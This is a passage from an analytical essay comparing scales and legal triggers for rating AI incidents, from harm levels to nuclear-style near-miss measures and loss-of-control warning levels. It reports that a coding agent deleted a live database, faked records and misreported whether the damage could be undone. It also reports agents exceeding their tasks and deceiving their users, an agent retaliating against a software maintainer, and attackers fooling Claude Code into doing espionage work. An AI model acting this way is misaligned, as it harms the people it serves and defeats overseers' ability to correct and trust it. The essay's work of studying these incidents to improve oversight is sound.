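| 5 Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance | Global democratic collapse |

The levels are very wide. A crash that kills 100 people and a disaster that kills 900,000 both get a 4, and a 5 covers everything from just over a million deaths to extinction. Losses between $10 billion and $100 billion have no level.

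### How a language model assigns the ratings

MIT uses a language model to classify about 1,600 incidents, and nobody there reads all of them. The original tool, described in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025), sent two separate requests per incident to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. In the first, the model summarised the reports and listed the harms. In the second, it received only that structured list and rated the severity of each harm. Mylius excluded the reports' commentary from the second step because it had led the model to misclassify incidents. The model also writes a short reason for each rating, so a reviewer can trace a mistake. A company called Arcola AI now runs the process.

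Spot-checks in 2025 suggested that the model's rating differed from a person's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents. The two disagreed more often in categories that depend on wording than in those with numbers. A two-point error is large on this scale, since it corresponds to a factor of about 10,000 in the financial column.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a more careful but small test. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the reports on ten incidents and independently rated each incident in ten categories, then discussed their differences and reached a consensus. Before the discussion, their agreement on severity was only 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

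The reviewers may have agreed more often than this figure suggests. When nearly every rating is a 1, two people will often match by chance, and the measure discounts those matches. For example, suppose two people each give a 1 to 90 items out of 100 and a 2 to the rest. If they match on 88 of the 100, they score 0.33. But a low score still means the reviewers often disagreed about the few harms that weren't negligible, which are the ones that matter.

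Several of the eight language models tested agreed with the consensus at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other, so the tracker's website describes the tool's agreement with experts as comparable to that between two experts. This standard is easier to meet than it sounds, because a consensus contains fewer random errors than one person's ratings. If each reviewer's ratings had a correlation of 0.56 with the truth, and their errors were independent, the correlation between two reviewers would be only 0.31. A model as good as one reviewer should score about 0.56 against a perfect consensus, so a model could score above 0.31 and still be worse than a reviewer.

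The models had more trouble placing incidents in the risk tiers of the EU AI Act, where four of the eight did worse than chance. After the team clarified the instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, did as well as the reviewers. But the team tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to write them. It plans a larger study that holds some incidents back for testing.

People seem to agree more easily on what kind of harm occurred than on how bad it was or could have been. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents that harmed children or credibly risked harming them, and two researchers independently coded a random 150. Their agreement was 0.73 on the category of harm and 0.58 on whether to flag a worst case. These figures come from different statistics and can't be compared exactly with MIT's 0.31. Still, they give no reason to think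 ratings of realized harm are much more reliable than judgements about what might have happened.

### What the ratings look like

Most of the ratings are 1s. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed a June 2026 copy of the tracker's data, which contained 1,498 incidents. The tracker rated direct, indirect and inferred harm in each of the ten categories it then used, giving each incident 30 ratings. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents (78%) were rated 1 and ten were rated 5.

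Even ten seems too many. If the tracker uses the FutureTech thresholds, each of those incidents cost at least $100 billion, ten times the damage from NotPetya. The model may be counting falls in share prices. In February 2023, Google's parent company lost about $100 billion of market value in a day after its chatbot Bard got a fact wrong in an advertisement. Few people would consider that loss as severe as a million deaths.

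Ratings in other categories hardly vary. In an earlier version of the tracker, in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Severity*, only one incident was rated above 1 for direct environmental damage. Ratings for toxic and malicious content had become more severe over seven years, with fewer 1s each year, though this may only reflect people submitting more serious cases.

Like the Observatory's scores for scheming, the levels are only an ordering, so an average rating has no clear meaning. Giudici and colleagues avoid averages, but their results show that other summaries can easily mislead too. Malicious content ranks first and environmental damage last on one of their indices, which measures how far the direct ratings in a category reach up the scale. The two swap places on their other main indices, which measure how unevenly incidents are spread across the levels. Giudici and colleagues suggest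 that the categories at the top may deserve a closer look when setting priorities, but concede that a high value doesn't show greater severity. Environmental damage ranks first for unevenness because nearly every incident has the same rating for it, a 1, so its high value mostly reflects low severity.

### A million deaths or $10 billion

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) also used FutureTech's scale, but to forecast harm. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. In late 2025, 272 experts considered 24 risks from AI. For each risk, they divided 100 points among the scale's five levels, according to how likely they thought each level of harm was by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual.

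On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception and weapons design. If governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions, five risks would still exceed 10%, and all 24 would exceed 5%.

A 5 could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, because the instructions told experts to use the highest level that any type of harm reached. A loss of $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's annual economic output. These numbers are therefore easy to misread as the chance of a million deaths. An expert who saw a 1% chance of a million deaths and a 20% chance of a $100 billion loss should have answered at least 20%. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some experts may have focused on one type of harm, such as financial loss, because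 it was easier to quantify.

The thresholds imply a price for a human life, although nobody set out to choose one. At the top of level 4, one million deaths sit beside a loss of $10 billion:

$10,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 deaths = $10,000 per death

The dollar value the scale implies for each death also changes between levels. At the bottom of level 4, 100 deaths are matched with $100 million, or $1 million per death. At the bottom of level 5, a million deaths are matched with $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. The US Department of Transportation values preventing one death at about $13 million when it decides whether a safety measure is worth its cost. At that value, a million deaths would equal a loss of $13 trillion, 1,300 times the top of the level 4 band.

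The mismatch can reverse a ranking. A market crash that costs $100 billion gets a 5, while an epidemic that kills 900,000 people gets a 4 for physical harm. Similarly, Saeri and colleagues suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million, though both thresholds are at level 5.

In fairness to Mylius, he intends the levels only as a relative measure within each category, and explicitly doesn't claim that a 3 in one category equals a 3 in another. But people compare across categories anyway. The Delphi study did so by taking the highest level, and MIT offers a chart of incidents that caused "severe or catastrophic harm" of any type, where a 4 for privacy counts the same as a 4 for deaths.

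Some incidents can be compared without an exchange rate between categories. If one incident rates at least as high as another in every category, and higher in at least one, it is worse. Among the first incidents in the tracker, a 2018 air disaster has a 4 for direct physical harm and a 1 for malicious content, and an accident that hurt warehouse workers has a 2 and a 1. If their other ratings are the same, the air disaster was worse. A 2015 incident that exposed children to malicious content has a 1 for physical harm and a 3 for malicious content, so the rule can't rank it against either of the others.

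To rank unlike harms, someone has to choose an exchange rate, and it is better to do so openly. If the rate were $10 million per death, 100 deaths would be equivalent to $1 billion and a million deaths to $10 trillion. That would make the dollar and death columns consistent. Agreeing on a price for voter suppression or a leak of medical records would be much harder, and a single total would hide that disagreement, so for most purposes it is more honest to report separate ratings.

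### When companies have to report

Lawmakers have to settle the comparison, because a company needs to know whether it must file a report. The European Union, California and New York each use a list of triggers, any one of which requires a report.

The EU AI Act defines a "serious incident" by its consequences, mostly without numerical thresholds, so a single death is enough. Under *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk AI system must report an incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused it or probably did. Each case also has a final deadline, counted from the day the provider or, where applicable, the organisation using the system learns of the incident. The first report may be incomplete. The provider must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could obscure the cause.

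California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of the most advanced models. One kind of "critical safety incident" under the law depends on its definition of "catastrophic risk": a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few specified things, such as helping to make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

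New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Sidhu and colleagues report that its final version adopts California's definition of a critical safety incident.

| Law | Trigger | Must harm have occurred? | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | A death | Yes | 10 days |
| EU | Serious harm to someone's health, to property or to the environment | Yes | 15 days |
| EU | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days |
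| EU | A breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | A breach must have occurred, but not an injury or a loss | 15 days, or 2 if widespread |
| California, New York | Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury | Yes | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York |
| California, New York | Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Yes | Same |
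| California, New York | Loss of control of a model causes death or injury | Yes | Same |
| California, New York | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | No | Same |

California shortens the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

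The word "catastrophic" means very different things in these documents. California's threshold of 50 people would be a 3 on the FutureTech scale, where a catastrophe starts at a million deaths, 20,000 times as many. The law is also more consistent in how it weighs harm to people against money. Its thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion imply about $20 million per person, much closer to the figure American regulators use than to $10,000. An earlier version of the RAISE Act used 100 people and $1 billion, or $10 million per person.

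That earlier version would also have covered more events where nobody was hurt. For example, it would have counted a model acting on its own, without a user's request, if this gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under the final version, a loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone or if another trigger applies.

The European Union's rules are currently weaker than they look. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The reporting duty in Article 73 has applied since August 2, 2026, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk were postponed, so it is hard to say which systems the duty covers in the meantime. Even after those rules take effect, most systems already on the market will be exempt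 unless their design changes significantly. A separate article requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay.

### The waterworks on a harm scale

The waterworks incident would rate very low on a harm scale. No one drank the water, so the physical rating is 1. If the utility spent $50,000 flushing its pipes, the financial rating would be 2, the highest the incident would receive. The incident would not meet the EU's definition, because it caused no serious harm and no irreversible disruption. It would not meet California's either, because although the agent took a password from the utility, it didn't injure anyone or deceive the model's developer.

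If the engineer had arrived late and forty people had fallen ill, the physical rating would have been 2, or "minor". California would require an injury from loss of control of a frontier model to be reported within 15 days. In Europe, the duty to report would depend on whether a program that schedules maintenance is high-risk. Under the July regulation, software meant only for efficiency or automation doesn't perform a safety function. But the amended definition also covers components whose failure endangers health, so lawyers could argue for either classification.

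Harm scales still have strengths. Deaths and repair bills leave records that both sides of an argument can check, so a company can't dismiss a death as hypothetical. Nor can a campaigner rate a harmless fault a 5 because it might have ended badly. Within one category, analysts can also compare old and new incidents to see whether injuries from a type of system are becoming more severe. A scale of realized harm also suits decisions about compensation and punishment, which should depend largely on the harm done.

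But these strengths come from leaving out potential severity. Every space shuttle flight that returned with damaged O-rings before *Challenger* would have been rated 1 for physical harm, as would the valve that stuck open at Davis-Besse in 1977. Sorting either record by harm would have put these warnings at the bottom of the list, among thousands of trivial faults, even though the ratings were correct.

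The European Commission says one aim of Article 73 is to detect risks early. A duty triggered by harm can do that when the same mechanism causes small harms before large ones, as when a medical system injures one patient before it injures hundreds. It works badly when the first harm a failure causes is already large.

California's trigger for deception is the exception, since it applies before anyone is hurt. A company must judge whether a model's deception shows a materially higher risk of an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The definition gives no method for estimating that risk, and the same company that makes the estimate would have to file the report.

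## Scales that measure how close an event came to disaster

To rank a serious warning above a trivial fault when neither caused harm, raters have to measure something else, such as how many safeguards failed or how likely a disaster still is. Nuclear regulators, astronomers and health officials have done this for years, and researchers have begun to propose similar measures for AI.

### The nuclear scale

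In 1990 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency developed the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale, or INES. Levels 1 to 3 are "incidents" and levels 4 to 7 are "accidents", and each step up stands for roughly a tenfold increase in severity. Under the IAEA's *The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale User's Manual* (2009), raters judge an event in three areas:

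- **People and the environment:** the radiation doses people received or, in accidents with a large release, the amount of radioactive material that escaped.
- **Barriers and controls:** how badly the barriers inside a plant failed, even if nothing got out.
- **Defence in depth:** how far the safeguards against an accident had stopped working.

On the IAEA's nuclear event scale, an event gets the highest of its three ratings. Three Mile Island is rated 5 because of the damage inside the plant, although people nearby received tiny doses. An accident that kills one person by radiation is rated 4. The IAEA chose not to rate large releases by dose because a prompt evacuation can keep doses low, and a low rating would then hide what had happened at the plant.

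The third area covers near misses. At most facilities, raters work out the worst that could have happened if every safeguard had failed, which depends largely on how much radioactive material was there. They then count the independent safeguards that still worked. For an operating reactor, they consider how likely an event was to occur that would require the weakened safeguards. They can raise the rating by one level if a single cause disabled several safeguards, or if the staff had poor procedures or a poor attitude to safety.

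An event with no actual consequences can't rate above 3 on the scale, however close it came to disaster. The precursor programme estimated a 6 in 1,000 chance that the hole in the reactor lid at Davis-Besse in 2002 would lead to core damage, but the cap meant the hole could never have rated as high as one death from a mishandled industrial radioactive source. The cap keeps guesswork out of the top levels, but if two harmless events both rate 3, the scale can't show that one revealed a much larger danger.

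The IAEA also excludes deliberate acts from INES. An AI version of the scale could hardly exclude them, since one of the main worries about AI is that a model will work around its safeguards on purpose.

### Fukushima's four ratings

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The country's regulator issued four provisional ratings in a month, and the Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2011) published the reasons for each.

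| Date | Level | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| March 11 | 3 | Units 1 and 2 had lost all power and, with it, emergency cooling |
| March 12 | 4 | After an explosion at Unit 1, the regulator judged that more than 0.1% of the core's radioactive material had escaped |
| March 18 | 5 | Several percent of the core's material had escaped, and there were signs of fuel damage at Units 2 and 3 |
| April 12 | 7 | Two estimates put the release to the atmosphere at 370,000 and 630,000 terabecquerels (a unit of radioactivity) |

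According to the IAEA's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Update Log* (2011), the regulator had rated Units 1, 2 and 3 separately at 5 and then combined them into one event rated 7. The higher rating came from a new estimate of the release, not from combining the units. Level 7 starts at several tens of thousands of terabecquerels. If the three reactors released 370,000 terabecquerels between them, at least one released 123,000 or more, which is enough for a 7 by itself.

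For 25 days Fukushima's official rating was the same as Three Mile Island's, although most of the release had already happened. A spokesman for the regulator blamed a delay in getting reliable monitoring data, according to Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Japan ups Fukushima nuke crisis severity to 7, same as Chernobyl*. The government later conceded that the higher rating should have come sooner. The late rating mattered less than it might have, because the IAEA tells governments not to base emergency measures on INES. Japan had issued its order for people within 20 kilometres to leave on March 12, when the rating was still 4.

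The IAEA's *The Use of the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale* (2014) looks back at what officials could have known in the first days. The loss of cooling alone justified a rating of 3. Nobody knew whether the cores had melted, so the barrier rating could have been as high as 5. The size of the release was also unknown, so the release rating could have been as high as 7. The true level was between 3 and 7, which is about a 10,000-fold range in severity. The regulator had based its rating on confirmed damage, so the rating was at the bottom of that range.

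The IAEA now advises officials in this position to say "at least Level 3" and to explain any later change. It also warns that frequent changes can make it seem that nobody understands the situation. Saying "at least 3" is more honest than saying "3", but many listeners will remember only the number. Officials could also give the top of the range and say how likely they think that level is.

### Asteroids

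Astronomers use the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10, to rate asteroids that might hit the Earth. The Planetary Society's *How astronomers rank dangerous asteroids (and what that means for you)* explains that the level depends on the chance of a collision and the energy of the impact. Richard Binzel, who created the scale, says in Smithsonian magazine's *The Riskiest Asteroid Ever Is No Longer a Threat* that an object less than about 100 metres across returns to Level 0 once its chance of impact drops below 1 in 1,000. LSU Law's *The Torino Impact Hazard Scale* describes Level 10 as a certain collision that "may threaten the future of civilization as we know it". When the asteroid 2024 YR4 reached Level 3 in early 2025, the radio station WOKV reported that no object had ever rated above 4.

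The asteroid 2024 YR4 was about 50 metres across, big enough to do serious local damage. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) reports that the estimated chance of impact was 3.1% on February 18, the highest ever recorded for an object of that size or larger, and 1.5% a day later. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN, 2025), which issues a notice when the chance reaches 1%, estimated it at 0.004% on February 24.

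The estimated chance that a harmless asteroid will hit the Earth often rises before it falls to zero. Suppose an asteroid could be anywhere along a line 100 Earth widths long on a given date, and the Earth is on that line. The chance of a hit is about 1%. If better tracking shortens the line to 32 Earth widths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3%. Further tracking will usually show that the asteroid is elsewhere on the line, and the chance drops to zero. If the 3% was accurate, this happens 97 times out of 100, so the drop doesn't show that anyone exaggerated. When Binzel revised the scale, Rayl (2005) quoted him as stressing that continued tracking almost always brings the level down to 0.

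Early ratings on the two scales therefore mean different things. Fukushima's was likely to rise because it covered only the damage confirmed so far, whereas the asteroid's gave the chance of an impact that hadn't happened and was likely to fall. An early rating of an AI incident is hard to interpret unless the raters say whether it describes confirmed damage or the chance of future harm.

Astronomers can also agree on probabilities more easily than AI analysts can, because anyone with a good enough telescope can measure an asteroid's orbit and use physics to calculate the chance of impact. ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* gives the agency's estimate as 2.8% on the day NASA's peaked at 3.1%. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI, the two groups' estimates of the probability of an existential catastrophe were still more than a hundredfold apart after months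 of discussion, so the groups would reach different ratings on a Torino scale for AI.

### Notification after a single case

Health officials often can't calculate the probability of a pandemic either. The International Health Regulations, a treaty that binds nearly every country, therefore use simpler rules. A government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing even one case of smallpox, SARS, polio caused by a wild virus, or human influenza of a new subtype. It must also report any other event if it answers yes to at least two of four questions: is the impact serious, is the event unusual or unexpected, could it spread across borders, and could it lead to restrictions on travel or trade?

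Today the first confirmed case at Fort Dix would be enough. The virus in the first Wuhan pneumonia patients was not on any list, so officials would have had to rely on the questions, but a serious and unusual cluster of cases satisfies two of them.

A rule this sensitive will produce many false alarms, but they cost little if they lead only to a report. Suppose a report costs $10,000 to file and read and removes 1% of the risk of a $10 billion catastrophe. By the earlier formula, the report is worth filing if the probability of the catastrophe is above $10,000 ÷ (0.01 × $10 billion), or 1 in 10,000.

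A list of reportable AI incidents might include a model copying its own weights to an outside computer, or an agent switching off the software that monitors it. A company would only have to establish that such an event had happened, not estimate the risk as California's trigger for deception requires. The list would have to exclude staged tests on simulated computers, or there would be so many reports of ordinary safety research that the others would be hard to find. An AI rule would also need general questions, like the ones for unlisted diseases, to cover kinds of failure nobody had thought to list.

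### Warning levels for loss of control

Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, borrow a method from Cold War intelligence. Analysts wrote down in advance what an enemy would probably do before attacking, then watched for those signs. The report lists seven "indicators" that people may be losing control of an AI system:

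- **Scheming:** covertly pursuing the wrong goals while appearing to cooperate.
- **Manipulation:** finding and exploiting vulnerable users or weak oversight.
- **Deception:** systematically giving people false beliefs.
- **Self-preservation:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorized resource acquisition:** obtaining access, data or human help beyond what the system is allowed.
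- **Goal misgeneralization:** competently pursuing a goal that gave the right results in training but is wrong elsewhere.
- **Model and behaviour drift:** gradually becoming less truthful or less compliant with safety rules during use.

The warning levels depend on where these behaviours appear, how often, and in what combination:

| Level | Criteria |
|---|---|
| 0 Baseline | No indicator observed in research, testing or real use |
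| 1 Low | Indicators observed only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 Medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator; any such behaviour in real use remains sporadic |
| 3 High | Several incidents in real use with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system or context; behaviour that becomes more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
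| 4 Severe | Widespread incidents in real use; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; systems that can operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
| 5 Emergency | Control has fundamentally failed, corrections don't work, and people, the economy and national security suffer harm at scale; or a system has pursued the wrong goals autonomously, with effects that cascade through connected systems or critical infrastructure |

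One event can meet the criteria for two of these levels. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe a coding assistant that deleted a company's live database in 2025, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the loss and falsely claimed that the deletion couldn't be undone. They call the case isolated and quickly contained, which makes it a 2. But they also link it to deception, self-preservation and scheming. The criteria for a 4 include concealment, measurable harm and three indicators in a single case. The report joins some criteria with "and/or" and others with semicolons, so a reader can't tell whether a 4 requires all of them or only one.

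In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma offers a clearer rule, which is that the step from 3 to 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation. That would keep the database case at 2, since a rollback turned out to be possible. Early in an incident, though, investigators may not know what they can reverse.

Part of the problem is that the levels are used to describe both the general situation and individual incidents. Their models include Britain's terrorism threat levels, which do the former, and an American scale for cyber incidents, which does the latter. The criterion "widespread incidents" fits a general situation, while "three or more indicators in a single case" fits an individual incident. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues decline to say which level the world had reached by February 2026. Read literally, their criteria put it at 3 or higher,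 because the Loss of Control Observatory had already counted hundreds of incidents from everyday use that winter.

The scheme can also rate laboratory behaviour too high. In one of the report's examples, a game-playing program had always found a coin at the right-hand end of the course during training. When researchers moved the coin to the middle, the program ignored it and ran to the end. By itself this is a harmless Level 1, but a few similar studies would count as several findings on one indicator, which is enough for Level 2, the same rating as a deleted database. The report also counts insecure code as goal misgeneralization, citing a study that found vulnerabilities in about 12% of more than 7,700 AI-generated files. Insecure code is common in real use, so if one criterion is enough for Level 4, ordinary bad programming would qualify.

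Raters depend on the developer more for some indicators than for others. A customer can notice unexpected network connections or unusual requests for permission. Usually only the developer can see unlogged changes to a model or check its full reasoning for gaps and invented explanations.

### METR's tiers

METR, a research group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, grades incidents by how much oversight would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* scores each of 44 cases for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and for deception. Both scores have four tiers. In the lowest, the agent stays within its task. Higher up, it gets around routine security or monitoring, and at the top it resists people actively investigating it or trying to shut it down. A language model then ranks the cases within each tier.

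In 25 cases the agent both overreached and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases. This is somewhat reassuring about those cases, but any agents that did erase the evidence would probably be missing from the list.

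METR also compares the worst cases with a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without their operators' permission or control. Some incidents were nearly severe enough to start a minimal one, but the agents seemed far from able to keep it running against a determined effort to shut it down.

The tiers overlap less than the Institute for Security and Technology's levels, because an agent that only an active investigation could stop must have got past routine checks. But the tiers don't account for what was at stake. An agent that skilfully hides its cheating on a programming test can score higher for deception than one that openly poisons a reservoir. METR reduces the laboratory problem by excluding tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, though 18 of the cases come from its own tests of what models can do.

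Those 18 tests used models that companies had shared with METR. Another 21 cases come from Anthropic's published safety reports, three from an OpenAI blog post, and two from companies that provided them anonymously. Every case therefore depended on a developer's cooperation. Anthropic supplied nearly half the cases, possibly because it publishes more than its competitors, so the list can't show whose agents behave worst.

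### Five ratings for the waterworks

On a harm scale, the waterworks incident was close to the bottom. These designs would treat it more seriously, but each depends on a different fact:

| Design | Result | What the rater needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Modelled on INES | 3, the maximum for a harmless event, if poisoning a town counts as a major accident | Whether any working safeguard remained; the utility can check |
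| Modelled on the Torino scale | No rating until someone estimates the chance of a disaster | How often such agents look for passwords; the developer is best placed to measure this |
| Single-case notification | Reportable, if the list includes agents that use passwords nobody gave them | Whether the agent used the password; the utility has the login records |
| Institute for Security and Technology | 2 as an isolated case, arguably 4 because the agent left its limits and got past a safety control | Whether other customers have seen the same thing, and how to read the criteria |
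| METR | A middle tier for overreach, low for deception | Whether the agent knew it was exceeding its task; this may require the developer's record of its reasoning |

### Speculation and late warning

Ratings of potential harm are open to the objection that they depend partly on what the rater imagines. Two raters can agree on every fact about the waterworks, yet one pictures harm to a single town while the other pictures the same agent at a thousand utilities. Their ratings then mostly reflect what they already believed about AI, and a company has good grounds to dismiss the higher one. If raters also give alarming scores to odd behavior seen in a laboratory, people will learn to ignore the scores.

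The main argument for rating potential harm, from the IAEA's manual, is that most nuclear safety events are failures of equipment or procedure that hurt nobody. Raters who looked only at consequences would put all of these at 0 and learn nothing about which ones mattered. Rating only actual harm therefore means the warning always comes late, but a rating of potential harm can come late too. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues admit that the systems concerned may already be in large-scale use by the time their Level 4 applies.

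Nuclear raters can limit speculation because the material in a reactor or container determines how bad an accident could get. AI raters can partly copy this approach by starting with what the agent could reach, such as the customers of one waterworks. That limit is less reliable when an agent can gain new access by itself, as this one did, so raters have to decide how much further access to assume and state that assumption. They could publish one rating for the plant as it was and another that assumes other utilities run the same agent. A reader who finds the second unrealistic can ignore it and still learn from the first that a passing engineer was the town's only remaining safeguard.

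## Documented AI incidents put to the test

The waterworks incident was invented for the argument, so its facts are clearer than those of real incidents. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) applied eight criteria to ten real incidents. The criteria are meant to show governments which AI incidents need an international response. For each incident, the researchers asked whether applying the criteria would have led to escalation, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They then varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the answer would change.

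### The eight criteria

Each incident ends in one of three classes. "Escalate" means that countries need to coordinate, "alert" means that they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means that the incident needs no international response. Assessors take the criteria in order:

1. **AI causation:** Did an AI system help cause the event, and how sure are the assessors? If it didn't, they discard the incident.
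2. **Scope:** Does existing law exclude this kind of event, as many AI laws exclude military uses? If so, they discard it.
3. **Immediate escalation:** Did a model help someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did a model's weights leave the developer's hands, or did the developer lose control of the model? Any of these is enough to escalate, even if nobody has been hurt.
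4. **Pattern:** Does the incident share a root cause with other recent ones? If so, assessors judge the whole group together.
5. **Harm:** Which of MIT's categories of harm does the incident fall into (5a), and has the harm reached level 4 or 5 (5b)?
6. **Spread:** Do countries have to work together to contain it?
7. **Irreversibility:** Has permanent damage in one country affected others?
8. **Near miss:** Did a narrowly averted incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

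Harm at level 4 or above triggers escalation if it also spreads across borders. Less severe incidents can still prompt an alert if they are near misses or matter to several countries. The third criterion is copied from the public health rule that a single case of smallpox requires notification. The fourth is copied from the Digital Operational Resilience Act, an EU law that requires financial firms to add up computer failures with the same root cause.

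Gomez and colleagues considered 27 possible factors and left out novelty, because novelty alone doesn't justify escalation and they thought the pattern and near-miss criteria covered what mattered about it. But a new kind of failure has no earlier cases with which to form a pattern. If it does little harm, it can qualify for escalation only as a near miss or as one of the three emergencies in the third criterion.

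| Incident | Result | Deciding criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese-linked espionage using Claude Code | Escalate | 3 |
| Sexualized images made with Grok | Escalate | 4 and 5b |
| Exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents | Alert | 8 |
| Psychological harm among chatbot users | Escalate | 4 and 5b |
| Coding agent's attack on a software maintainer | Alert | Probably 8 |
| Alleged ricin plot in India | Discard | Probably 1 |
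| Israeli military's reported use of AI to pick targets | Discard | 2 |
| OpenAI's alleged failure to report a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | 1 |
| Russian influence campaigns with AI-generated news | Escalate | 4, 6 and 7 |
| Russian-linked websites planting propaganda in AI training data | Escalate | 4, 6 and 7 |

The Moltbook case shows how useful the near-miss criterion can be. Security researchers got into the platform's database in under three minutes and found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million authentication tokens, which let software log in. Gomez and colleagues rated the realized harm at 2 to 3 and the potential harm at 4 to 5, which a scale of realized harm alone would not have captured.

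The ricin case is more worrying. Indian authorities said they had disrupted a plot to use the poison, but nobody had confirmed that AI played any part, and the accused already knew some toxicology. Discarding the case treats an unknown chance of AI involvement as zero. A fourth class, for incidents to reassess when investigators know more, would fix this.

### Espionage with Claude Code

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it linked to the Chinese state, using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code to break into organisations in several countries. The group had built software that divided each attack into small tasks and passed them to Claude. By Anthropic's account, the operators told Claude that it was doing defensive tests for a security firm. Claude then did 80–90% of the work, and a few of the roughly 30 attempted break-ins succeeded. Claude also claimed to have found passwords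 that turned out not to work, which slowed the attackers down. Anthropic banned the accounts.

Claude was doing what its users asked, so the campaign is weak evidence about models that pursue aims of their own. It is much better evidence that a small team can now attack many targets at once. Newer models also make the kind of errors that held the group back less often. To estimate the danger, an analyst would want to know how the success rate changes from one model to the next.

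Gomez and colleagues report that the campaign triggered immediate escalation, but it doesn't clearly match any of the three emergencies in their third criterion. It involved no weapon of mass destruction or stolen weights, and Anthropic kept enough control to shut the accounts down. If tricking a model into helping counts as loss of control, much ordinary misuse does too, and the criterion would trigger escalation far more often than a short list of emergencies should.

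### Sexualized images from Grok

Around the start of 2026, thousands of people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to make sexualized images of real people without their consent, including minors. Gomez and colleagues, citing the research group AI Forensics, give a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days. That averages more than 11,000 an hour, well above the reported peak, so the two groups were probably counting different things. For example, the Center's count may include images of people who had consented.

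An analyst can see how the failure worked without settling how many images were made. Hardly anything stopped the requests, so the number of images depended mostly on demand. Most of the danger had also already turned into harm, which the company could limit by restricting the feature. The Grok case therefore did much more harm than the waterworks incident, but an analyst can learn less from it about dangers that nobody has seen yet.

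### The agent and the maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent submitted a change to Matplotlib, a widely used library for drawing charts. A volunteer who maintains the library rejected it. The agent then looked up the volunteer's work online and published a blog post accusing the volunteer of prejudice. The case scored 8 out of 9 in the Loss of Control Observatory's data, higher than any other, but it would rank near the bottom on a scale of harm done.

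The two ratings differ because the Observatory scores evidence of scheming, and the post was unusually clear evidence that an agent would put pressure on a person who stood in its way. How much the post reveals depends on who was responsible for it. Gomez and colleagues list both the operator and the underlying model as unidentified. An anonymous person later claimed to be the operator and denied telling the agent to write the post. If that's true, the agent chose to retaliate by itself, and other agents built on the same model might do so too. If the operator secretly asked for the post, then a person used a new tool to harass a volunteer.

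That uncertainty may explain why Gomez and colleagues gave the case only an alert, even though they classify it under "loss of control", which would normally mean immediate escalation. Nobody can show that a developer lost control of a model without knowing which model it was. Investigators could still learn something by giving several models the same rejected contribution a few hundred times and counting how often they retaliate.

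### Psychological harm among chatbot users

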